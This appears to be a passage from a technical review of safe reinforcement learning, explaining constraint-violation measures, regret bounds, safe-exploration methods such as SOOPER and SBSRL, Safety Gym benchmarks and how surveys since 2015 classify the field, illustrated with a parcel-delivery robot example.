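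Some methods can also start from an unsafe policy. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the violation stays within a proven bound throughout training if the initial policy is safe, and otherwise shrinks until it reaches that bound.

### Knowing what can happen next

In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) asked how much a learner has to know to respect a limit at every step and still learn to perform well. They measured performance by regret, here the total shortfall in reward across episodes compared with the best safe policy. If regret is sublinear in the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode approaches zero.

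Their learner does not know the transition probabilities, but it does know which states could follow each action. They argue that no safe algorithm can achieve sublinear regret without this knowledge, because it would have to guess and could be wrong in either direction:

- If it wrongly believes that an action can lead to an unsafe state, it never tries that action. When the action belongs to the best policy, the learner loses reward in every episode.
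- If it wrongly believes that an action cannot lead to an unsafe state, it may try the action and end up there.

For the parcel robot, this means somebody has to specify in advance that route C can end at the bottom of the stairwell. Under a limit of 1 per step, the robot then never takes route C. It stays safe because it never has to discover the stairwell. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needed similar information about which transitions were possible.

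Shi and colleagues also show that without a safe starting point, the learner cannot avoid unsafe states in the first episode. Their algorithm therefore starts from a known set of states and actions that stays safe for a whole episode. They assume that transition probabilities and costs are linear functions of known features. Under these assumptions, the algorithm stays within the limit at every step, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Running four times as many episodes would roughly halve the bound on average regret per episode.

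### Which methods promise safety, and when

According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that aim for safety after training usually guide the learner with soft penalties. These methods need weaker assumptions and scale to more complicated machines, partly because the agent may explore unsafe states. Most of those in the survey's table lack theoretical guarantees, even for the trained policy.

Methods that aim for safety during training work in two main ways. Some define a set of safe policies in advance and correct the learner whenever it leaves that set, which requires a lot of knowledge about the environment. Others start with one safe policy and add more as data confirm that they are safe. These need less prior knowledge but explore more cautiously. A 2017 method of the second kind trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall.

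Wachi and colleagues record when each algorithm in their survey guarantees safety. These are the counts for algorithms that learn by acting in the environment:

| Constraint | Algorithms | Safe during training | Safe only after training | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected budget | 18 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint chance constraint | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
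| Expected step limits | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Almost-sure budget | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Almost-sure fixed limit | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Almost-sure varying limits | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Guarantees during training are common for almost-sure limits and rare for expected budgets. Researchers who work on almost-sure limits tend to assume more, such as known equations of motion or a safe starting policy, so the difference does not show that these limits are easier to satisfy while learning. For example, the algorithm of Shi, Liang and Shroff, one of the two in the last row, has a guarantee that depends on the learner knowing which states can follow each action.

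The two surveys also classify some methods differently. Zhao and colleagues list RL-CBF, which corrects actions using a partly known model, among the methods for safety after training, while Wachi and colleagues credit it with safety during training as well. Zhao and colleagues list Recovery RL among the methods for safety during training, although they say violations are inevitable because its learned safety check can be wrong. Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for it. Knowing when a method is meant to be safe is therefore not enough to know what has been proved about its safety.

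Offline algorithms learn from a fixed set of past data, so they take no actions and cannot cause harm during training. Wachi and colleagues count them as safe during training for this reason, but for three of the five offline algorithms with expected budgets, they list no guarantee for the trained policy.

### Measuring the whole of training

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a shared set of simulated tasks for measuring safety throughout training. OpenAI wanted methods that would let a self-driving car learn to avoid accidents without having any. The suite has 18 tasks with safety constraints, in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path.

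*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed three measures: the trained policy's return, its cost per episode, and the average cost per step over all of training. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so even a learner that exactly met this rate would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. A four-legged robot trained for 100 million steps, so the same rate allowed 2.5 million unsafe steps.

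The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, as a share of the result for PPO without constraints. "Excess cost" is the amount by which a policy exceeded the budget at the end of training.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

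The two Lagrangian methods had almost no excess cost by the end of training, but their cost rate over the whole run was about a quarter of PPO's. Some of that cost was within the budget, since the rate counts all costs, not only the excess. Both methods also lost most of the return, and PPO-Lagrangian got almost none with the four-legged robot.

Ray and colleagues explain that learning involved so many unsafe events because standard algorithms that neither build a model nor store past experience have to keep experiencing such events to learn about them. They therefore recommend work on methods with a memory or a model. They also acknowledge that averaging cost over a long run can hide a dangerous beginning, and that a learner whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Formal measures of violations over time treat such cases differently.

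### Falling back on a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy from a simulator or past data. Their method, SOOPER, lets the agent try something new as long as it could still switch back to the cautious policy without exceeding its budget. At each step, the agent may take its proposed action $a_t$ only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

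The sum is the cost so far. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy from then on. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the agent switches back earlier in unfamiliar states.

Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 2, and the parcel robot has bumped into something once. Its model predicts a further cost of 0.5 if it takes the new action and then returns to the cautious policy. With an uncertainty penalty of 0.3, the total is 1.8 and the robot may go ahead. With a penalty of 0.8, the total is 2.3 and the cautious policy takes over.

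The agent practises in a learned model. Each practice run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the return that policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid the switch whenever it can safely earn more by continuing. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect useful data, and as the model improves, the agent needs the cautious policy less often.

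Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its expected budget in every episode and has sublinear regret. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics with known constants, and a known bound on how complicated the dynamics are. The cautious policy must also meet the budget under every model the designers initially consider possible. In practice, the method measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, so its safety depends on how well that disagreement predicts their errors.

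The researchers first trained cautious policies in simulators with altered physics, then continued training under the correct physics. SOOPER met the constraint throughout learning in all five tasks, and did at least as well as any other method that met it. They then tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the constraint on expected cost.

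### Checking a policy against many models

Vignola and colleagues argue that SOOPER's uncertainty penalty can make it too cautious. Their method, SBSRL, samples many possible models of the world and requires each new policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the real world, and the reduction covers the remaining difference. The method adjusts the samples to fit new data.

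The number of samples needed for the guarantee is roughly

$$M \approx \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\right) e^{\,m\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that no sample is close enough, $m$ is the number of state variables, and $B$ limits how far the real dynamics can differ from the initial model. The term $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the designers require a closer match. If the expression in brackets is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.05, a system with four state variables needs about 9,000 samples and one with eight needs about 27 million. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover so few.

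SBSRL also requires each policy to visit sufficiently uncertain parts of the world. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, the agent follows it. Once no safe policy can meet this requirement, exploration ends. The final policy is close to the best one the agent could reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The need for a continuous series can exclude good policies. For example, a robot may be able to pass a pillar safely on either side, while every policy in between steers it into the pillar. If it starts with a policy that passes on the left, it may never learn that passing on the right is faster.

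In two simulated balancing tasks, with five training runs each, SBSRL met the constraint in every episode and achieved nearly the best possible return. A version that checked policies only against the average model violated the constraint in both tasks. In three training runs on a real race car, SBSRL started from recorded driving data and improved on its initial policy without exceeding the limit on kinetic energy lost in collisions. The version that relied on an average estimate lost more energy in collisions during training.

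Both methods also assume that somebody resets the machine between episodes. Both teams name learning without resets as an open problem.

### When unsafe training is acceptable

Unsafe training is acceptable if its failures cannot harm anything that matters, as in a simulator. OpenAI suggests putting a barrier around a robot arm that is learning on a factory floor, or switching the arm off when someone comes close. Zhao and colleagues add that safety after training may be enough if an untrained agent is unlikely to cause harm and the risk grows only as the agent becomes more capable.

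A simulator's errors, however, become errors in the trained policy. Suppose the parcel robot's fall probability on route C is 0.002 in the simulator but 0.01 in the building, and the cap is 0.005. A robot that takes route C on every crossing stays well below the cap in the simulator but falls twice as often as the cap allows in the building. Running more simulated crossings would make the estimate of 0.002 more precise but would not correct the error.

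A bound on the simulator's error would help. If the designers knew that the simulator understated the risk by at most a factor of five, they could plan for a fall probability of 0.01 and let the robot take route C on half of its crossings. They would have to get that bound from real crossings or from reliable knowledge of the floor. For some tasks, an accurate simulator may not exist. Ray and colleagues expected that, because people are hard to simulate, more training would happen in the real world, where the agent's mistakes have consequences from the first episode.

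## Counting violations during learning

A learner that has to practise in the real world may break its constraint many times before it finds a good policy. Researchers measure this by adding up the violations during learning. The total depends heavily on whether safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

Suppose a learner runs $T$ episodes and chooses a policy $\pi_t$ before each one. Its constraint is the expected-cost budget $d$ of a CMDP, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy within that budget. Its regret in reward is the total shortfall against $\pi^*$:

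$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\right).$$

Violations can be added up in two ways:

$$\text{Weak violation:} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(J_c(\pi_t) - d\right)$$

$$\text{Strong violation:} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{0,\ J_c(\pi_t) - d\}$$

In the weak sum, an episode under budget cancels one over it. The strong sum counts only the excesses.

Suppose the building's manager closes route C, and the parcel robot has a budget of 1. The best policy is then to toss a coin between routes A and B, for an expected return of 7 and an expected cost of 1. Here are three ways to make 1,000 crossings:

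| Learner | Expected cost in each episode | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between A and B | 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 0 | 500 |
| Takes B 500 times, then A 500 times | 2 at first, then 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Tosses a coin before every crossing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three robots bump into things about 1,000 times and have no regret on average. If the first robot continues, its weak violation stays near zero, while its strong violation grows by 1 every two crossings.

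Müller, Alatur and colleagues object to the weak measure for this reason in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). Driving carefully in one episode does not undo an earlier crash. Regret in reward has the same flaw, because an unsafe policy can earn more than $\pi^*$ and so cancel an earlier shortfall. Strong regret counts only the shortfalls. The alternating robot has a strong regret of 500, since it earns 1 less than $\pi^*$ on each crossing by route A.

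The third robot shows a limit of the strong measure. It has no violations under this measure, although half its crossings have two bumps, because the measure uses only each policy's expected cost. Harmless steps can still offset harmful ones within an episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also rules out this offsetting by counting the excess at each step separately.

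### What slow growth promises

Most results in this field show only that total violation grows sublinearly in the number of episodes $T$, so the average per episode approaches zero. If strong violation grows as $\sqrt{T}$, it is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, ignoring constant factors. The average drops from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total rises tenfold and has no upper limit.

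Such a bound does limit how many episodes can go badly wrong. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that at most about $\sqrt{T}/\epsilon$ episodes can exceed the budget by $\epsilon$ or more. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, that is 2,000 episodes in a million. But a total violation of 1,000 still allows ten episodes in which the robot's policy is certain to send it down the stairwell, since each exceeds the budget by 99. Some researchers studying irreversible harm therefore ask for a total that itself shrinks to zero.

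### Why Lagrangian methods oscillate

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) proved the first $\sqrt{T}$ bounds on strong regret and strong violation for a learner that starts without knowing the transitions, rewards or costs. Before each episode, the learner solves a linear program using optimistic estimates, including the lowest costs that fit the data. The chosen policy may therefore exceed the budget, but running it produces data that correct the estimates. Estimation errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ observations, and summing $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{T}$ gives about $2\sqrt{T}$.

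Linear programs become slow in large problems, so Efroni and colleagues also analysed Lagrangian methods, which need less computation. They could bound only the weak regret and weak violation of these methods, and left open whether such methods could have strong guarantees.

However, these methods oscillate. By the time the policy complies with the budget, the multiplier has risen too far, so the policy becomes overcautious until the multiplier comes down again. This is why the parcel robot, with a budget of 0.5, kept switching between routes A and C, so that its policies were right only on average.

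Müller, Ramponi and colleagues got round this in 2023 with an extra penalty on the square of the excess cost. Their method has $\sqrt{T}$ bounds on strong regret and strong violation, but it has to begin by running a policy already known to be safe. The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues removed that requirement by using regularisation, which adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d) + \tau\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\right).$$

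The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is higher when the policy spreads its probability over several actions. It makes the policy change gradually as the price changes, where it would otherwise jump from one action to another. The second term pulls the multiplier towards zero at every update, which becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow (1 - \alpha\tau)\,\lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d),$$

or zero if that is negative. This works like friction on a pendulum. Each swing is smaller than the last, and the policy settles down.

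However, it settles on a policy that is over budget, because the multiplier stops moving only when $J_c(\pi) - d = \tau\lambda$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the parcel robot would take route C on 87 per cent of crossings, when its budget allows 50. With $\tau = 0.01$, the figure would fall to 53.9 per cent, but the friction would be ten times weaker. A learner has to compromise between the two errors, and the resulting bound on strong regret and violation grows as $T^{0.93}$. Halving the average violation that this bound allows takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt{T}$ bound.

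*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, October 2024) gives an efficient Lagrangian method that reaches $\sqrt{T}$ for both strong measures. After each episode, the learner sets the multiplier to one of two values rather than adjusting it gradually. It first makes an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost. If even that estimate is over budget, it sets the multiplier high enough that no policy can gain by breaking the constraint. Otherwise it sets the multiplier to zero. To choose the high value, the learner has to know how far below the budget the safest policy can stay.

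Two newer papers drop the assumption that some policy can stay strictly below the budget. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) obtains sublinear strong violation without it when costs come from a fixed distribution. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) also let rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. They prove $\sqrt{T}$ bounds on regret and strong violation, and their method's computing time does not depend on the number of states. The transitions, rewards and costs must be linear functions of known features, and the learner must see the full reward and cost functions after every episode. The comparison policy $\pi^*$ must also meet the budget in each episode. If $\pi^*$ only had to meet it on average across episodes, no algorithm could keep both regret and violation sublinear.

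### Bounded violation

A stronger guarantee limits total violation however long learning lasts. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) achieved this in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* by giving the learner a lower budget at first and gradually relaxing it. But their limit applies to weak violation, so the robot that alternates between routes A and B would never exceed it. The bound in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) has the same weakness, and it is an average over the models that the learner considers possible.

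Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, proved a constant bound on strong violation. They assume a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin, but the learner does not have to know it. The learner can break the constraint during a fixed number of episodes while it finds such a policy, and then uses that policy to stay within budget.

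"Constant" here means only that the bound doesn't depend on $T$. The bound grows as $1/M^4$, where $M$ is the largest margin any policy achieves. If $M = 0.01$ and we ignore other factors, the constant is 100 million, and a $\sqrt{T}$ bound would be lower for the first $10^{16}$ episodes.

None of these totals shows which episodes violate the constraint, so the final policy may be one that does. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) addresses both problems by combining regularisation with a safety margin. In the example with $\tau = 0.01$, the parcel robot would exceed its budget of 0.5 by 0.039. If the designers lower the budget to 0.461, the robot settles on taking route C exactly half the time.

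For weak violation, the margins only have to offset the errors in total. For strong violation, the margin has to cover the error in each episode separately, so it must not shrink faster than the error. Zuo and colleagues shrink it as $t^{-1/6}$. Strong violation then stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, but the margin reduces reward, and strong regret grows as $T^{5/6}$. They also prove that, with suitable fixed settings, the learner's policy eventually has no violation and a nearly optimal return.

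In tests on small random problems with 20 states and five actions, the method's violations stayed near zero, while two earlier methods oscillated and kept accumulating violations. Removing the regularisation brought the oscillations back. However, the theoretical margins were too cautious, so the tests used margins 100,000 times smaller, and the theorem does not cover the version that performed well.

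*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tightens the analysis of the 2024 regularised method for the final trained policy only. It shows that on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes are enough to bring that policy within $\epsilon$ of its targets, down from $\epsilon^{-14}$ in the earlier analysis. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is a million episodes instead of 100 trillion, before constant factors.

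### Zero violation

A learner can also stay within budget in every episode, with high probability, if it starts with a strictly safe policy and knows a limit on that policy's cost. Without such assumptions, no learner can do this and have sublinear regret, even in problems with a single state. Stradi and colleagues note that a "do-nothing" policy can often be the starting policy.

Their algorithm mixes the known policy with an untested one. If the known policy costs $\beta$ and the untested one costs at most $w$, the learner can use the untested policy in a share $q$ of episodes as long as $(1-q)\beta + qw \le d$. The largest such share is

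$$q = \frac{d - \beta}{w - \beta}.$$

Suppose the parcel robot has a budget of 0.5, route A has a known cost of 0, and route C is known only to cost at most 100 per crossing. The robot may try route C on one crossing in 200. Once its data show that route C costs at most 2 on average, it may take that route on a quarter of its crossings, and once the data lower that bound to the true average of 1, on half of them. If route A had cost 0.4, leaving a margin of 0.1, the robot could have started by trying route C on only about one crossing in 1,000.

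A thin margin therefore makes safe learning slow. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, worked out how slow. If $m$ is the margin of the known policy, mixing it in throughout gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}/m$. Their algorithm first searches, without leaving the budget, for a policy whose margin is at least half of the largest possible margin $M$, and then mixes in that policy instead. Its regret is of order

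$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{M} + \frac{1}{mM}.$$

With $m = 0.01$, $M = 0.1$ and a million episodes, this reduces the bound from 100,000 to 11,000, ignoring other factors. They also prove that no algorithm with zero violation can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the zero-violation guarantee to problems with linear structure. Its learner falls back on a known safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

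As of October 2026, the best guarantee depends on what the designers can assume about strictly safe policies:

| Result | Strong violation | Regret in reward | Strictly safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear program | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$, strong | not needed |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$, strong | known |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | $T^{0.93}$ | $T^{0.93}$, strong | exists |
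| Stradi and colleagues, October 2024 | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$, strong | exists, with known margin |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$, weak | not needed |
| Stradi and colleagues, March 2024 | constant | $\sqrt{T}$, weak | exists |
| Zuo and colleagues | nearly constant | $T^{5/6}$, strong | exists |
| Zuo and Stradi | zero | $\sqrt{T}$, weak | known |

"Zero violation" has a narrower meaning in these papers than in ordinary speech. Liu and colleagues define it as

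$$\Pr\left(J_c(\pi_t) \le d \ \text{ for every } t \le T\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The quantity inside the brackets is an expected cost, so individual runs can still go over budget. With a budget of 1, the parcel robot can take route C on every crossing, fall on some of them, and still have zero weak and strong violation.

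## How surveys have classified safe reinforcement learning since 2015

One survey may count a method as safe while another classifies it as offering no guarantee, because surveys use different criteria. Researchers had discussed risk in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s, but *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) credits García and Fernández with the first classification of the methods, in 2015. By 2021, the literature had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand, according to Brunke, Greeff and colleagues in *Safe Learning in Robotics*.

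### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández divide methods by the part of learning that they change:

- Some methods change the objective, which is what the agent tries to maximise. The new objective may be worst-case, risk-sensitive or constrained, or may use a measure from finance such as value at risk.
- Other methods keep the objective and change how the agent explores. They either give it outside knowledge or use a measure of risk to steer its choice of actions.

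Outside knowledge can be a good starting point, a set of demonstrations, or a teacher's advice. For example, the winners of a helicopter-hovering task at a 2009 competition started with policies known to fly without error. They included copies of these policies in a population of neural networks and evolved the population, allowing only slight changes to the copied policies.

When an agent learns with a teacher, either the agent or the teacher must decide when the agent needs help. In one early method, the agent asks for help when its scores for all possible actions are similar. This works badly in a maze, where the true scores are nearly equal almost everywhere. García and Fernández had developed an alternative, in which the agent asks when its current state is unlike any it has visited safely. A parcel robot using this rule would ask for help when it first came near the stairwell, but García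 and Fernández warn that by then it may be too late. In other methods, the teacher decides when to step in. For example, a person watching a robot might punish it by pressing a joystick button, then steer it somewhere suitable and hand back control.

The two categories overlap. García and Fernández admit that "the second category includes the first", because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. Constraints could belong to either category, since a constrained agent still maximises expected return, but García and Fernández count them as a change of objective. They also note that a risk measure used only to guide exploration would change categories if designers made it a constraint.

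Despite the overlap, the two categories roughly differ in when the agent is meant to be safe. Most methods that change the objective are meant to produce a safe trained policy, while most that change exploration are meant to keep the agent safe as it learns.

### Sorting by the guarantee

Later surveys often begin by classifying constraints. A 2021 survey by Liu, Halev and Liu, as described in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), divides them into cumulative and instantaneous constraints. A cumulative constraint may limit the discounted total cost, the average cost per step, or the probability that the total exceeds a budget. An instantaneous constraint applies at each step. It is explicit if designers can check it with a formula, as with the cost of a step, and implicit if they cannot, as with the probability of crashing.

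This division sorts constraints by the period they cover and ignores how certain the agent must be of meeting them. It therefore groups a cap on the probability of exceeding a budget with a limit on the average, and a cap on the probability of a crash at each step with an absolute ban.

Brunke and colleagues sort by certainty instead. They define three levels of safety, where $c_t \le 0$ means that the robot meets its constraint at step $t$:

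| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| III, hard | $c_t \le 0$ at every step |
| II, probabilistic | $\Pr(c_t \le 0) \ge p$ at every step |
| I, soft | A penalty for exceeding the limit, or a budget on expected total cost |

A CMDP budget is therefore at the lowest level, together with penalties that guarantee nothing. But a lower-level constraint can be stricter than a higher-level one. If a fall has a cost of 100 and the budget for expected cost is 1, the parcel robot can fall on at most 1 per cent of crossings, whereas a level II constraint with $p = 0.9$ would let it fall on up to 10 per cent.

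Zhao and colleagues cover only limits that apply at every step, and sort methods by whether they aim for safety during training or only afterwards. Within each group, they separate agents with a single policy from agents whose proposed actions pass through a separate safety layer. For methods that aim for safety during training, they also consider whether the designers have the machine's equations of motion, a simulator that they can query but not inspect, or only a model learned from data. Zhao and colleagues observe that every theoretical guarantee in their survey depends on an assumption about the machine or on other prior knowledge.

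Wachi and colleagues thought these surveys paid too much attention to methods. They sorted algorithms by form of constraint instead, because a designer has to choose a constraint before choosing an algorithm. They covered seven forms and studied how to convert between them.

### Sorting by mechanism, task or number of agents

Krasowski and colleagues study only methods with hard guarantees during both learning and deployment. All these methods check whether an action is safe, so the survey sorts them by what happens to unsafe actions. Suppose the parcel robot may move at up to 0.5 metres per second beside the stairwell, and its policy would choose 2:

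- *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the original. The robot might stop, or move at a random safe speed.
- *Action projection* picks the closest safe action, which is 0.5 metres per second.
- *Action masking* offers the policy only safe actions, so the robot never proposes a speed of 2.

The check may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. These methods therefore apply only where there is a model that covers everything relevant to safety. Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Training also went better when the agent received a penalty each time the safety check intervened.

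*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) covers safe reinforcement learning along with any other search in which trying a bad option can cause an irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to life. The option may be a policy or the settings for a laboratory experiment. The survey classifies algorithms by whether they aim to find the best option or to learn about an unknown function, and by whether the problem is an MDP.

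Their definition differs from a CMDP in two ways. First, it sets a budget of failures for the entire search, often zero, after which the algorithm has to stop. A parcel robot that always took route C would use up a budget of three falls in about 300 crossings on average, whereas a CMDP budget resets with every crossing. Second, it requires returnability, which means that in an MDP, a state is safe only if the agent can reach it without passing through unsafe states and can then return to a set of known safe states.

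Gu and colleagues organise their review around five practical questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data this takes, what applications exist, which benchmarks are fair and what challenges remain. They sort the methods by whether the agent uses a model of the world, but the categories overlap, since one 2021 method appears in both of their tables.

A 2025 survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, revised in April 2026, also classifies methods by the number of agents. Agents in the same environment may each have their own rewards and costs, or share a constraint such as avoiding collisions. If two parcel robots meet in a corridor, neither can guarantee that they won't collide, because the outcome depends on both. For single agents, the survey groups methods into constrained optimisation, shields and risk-sensitive learning.

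Another recent survey, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), focuses on two tools from control engineering. A Lyapunov function is like a measure of energy that must not rise, which keeps a machine close to a target state. A barrier function marks the edge of a set of safe states that the machine must not leave.

The main surveys compare as follows:

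| Survey | Sorting question | Categories | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández, 2015 | Which part of learning changes? | Objective; exploration | Active learning and safe optimisation |
| Kim and colleagues, 2021 | What is the aim, and is the problem an MDP? | Optimisation or learning; MDP or not | Worst-case and risk-sensitive objectives |
| Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021 | What period does the constraint cover? | Cumulative; instantaneous | Methods that use a model |
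| Brunke and colleagues, 2021 | How certain is safety? | Soft; probabilistic; hard | Perception, planning and multiple agents |
| Gu and colleagues, 2022 | What do practitioners need to know? | Policies; data; applications; benchmarks; challenges | Any division by strength of guarantee |
| Krasowski and colleagues, 2022 | What happens to an unsafe action? | Replacement; projection; masking | Soft and probabilistic methods; checks made only after training |
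| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | When must every step be safe? | During training; after training | Expected budgets and risk-sensitive objectives |
| Wachi and colleagues, 2024 | What form does the constraint take? | Seven forms | Worst-case and risk-sensitive objectives; returnability |
| Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025–26 | How do agents meet constraints, and how many agents are there? | Constrained optimisation; shields; risk-sensitive learning; multiple agents | Most robust and risk-sensitive methods |

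### Three methods under different labels

Three methods that check an agent's actions show how far the classifications can disagree:

- *Conservative Safety Critics* trains a safety critic, a learned function that predicts danger, and deliberately makes it overestimate. The agent keeps drawing actions from its policy until the critic accepts one.
- *SafeLayer* uses recorded data to learn how actions affect safety. It then changes each unsafe action as little as possible to bring it within the limit.
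- *Recovery RL* trains a safety critic and a cautious recovery policy on recorded data. The recovery policy takes over whenever the critic considers an action unsafe.

| Method | Zhao and colleagues | Wachi and colleagues | A third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Safety Critics | After training | Expected budget; no guarantee | Avoids unsafe actions during training with high probability (Gu and colleagues) |
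| SafeLayer | During training | Almost-sure fixed limit; guaranteed during and after training | Probabilistic (Krasowski and colleagues) |
| Recovery RL | During training | Expected visits to unsafe states; no guarantee | Probabilistic (Krasowski and colleagues) |

The three surveys each classify Conservative Safety Critics differently. Zhao and colleagues describe its purpose as safe exploration during training but list it among the methods for safety after training, probably because its critic learns alongside the policy and is unreliable at first. Recovery RL has a trained critic before it starts acting, which may be why they count it as safe during training. Gu and colleagues warn that, with Conservative Safety Critics, a few unsafe actions could still badly damage a robot.

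The surveys give different weight to an assumption behind SafeLayer. SafeLayer's correction is exact only if actions affect safety linearly, which Zhao and colleagues say is false for most real machines. Wachi and colleagues list the method as guaranteed safe during and after training. Krasowski and colleagues place it among methods that rely on probabilistic models and may occasionally miss an unsafe action. Kushwaha and colleagues say that it guaranteed zero violations during training on the tasks its developers tested. These descriptions can all be correct, but a reader who saw only the label "safe during training" would not learn about the linear assumption.

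A method's mechanism is easier to agree on. SafeLayer projects actions and Recovery RL replaces them, regardless of what anyone has proved about either method. But a designer can't use that classification to predict how often a robot will fall.

### From teachers to constraints

The table of methods in the 2015 survey has 30 entries, and only four of them use constraints. One requires a minimum expected return, one caps the variance of the return and one requires returnability. The fourth follows legal, business and resource rules in a tax-collection system for New York State. Teacher advice has 11 entries, more than any other category. Later surveys put most of these categories somewhere else:

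| Category in 2015 | Entries | Place in later surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher advice | 11 | Human intervention, as a kind of shield |
| Starting knowledge and demonstrations | 7 | Assumptions behind a guarantee, such as a safe first policy or recorded data |
| Constrained objectives | 4 | The main subject |
| Risk-sensitive objectives | 4 | Often constraints on variance or CVaR |
| Worst-case objectives | 2 | Robust reinforcement learning, as a neighbouring field |
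| Exploration steered by risk | 2 | No category of its own |

The table in Wachi and colleagues' 2024 survey lists 47 constrained algorithms, 23 of which use an expected budget. The survey covers only constrained methods, so the table doesn't show what share of the whole field uses constraints. The 2015 table has the opposite bias, because García and Fernández included some methods that their inventors had not designed for safety, especially among those that use outside knowledge.

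The review by Gu and colleagues gives a fairer comparison because it covers methods that reduce risk, resist attacks or avoid undesirable situations, as well as those that limit cost. Even so, at least 13 of the 20 entries in its two main tables mention constraints or CMDPs. No entry has a worst-case objective or a human teacher, and the one entry about CVaR uses it as a constraint. Narrower surveys therefore don't fully explain the growth of constrained methods.

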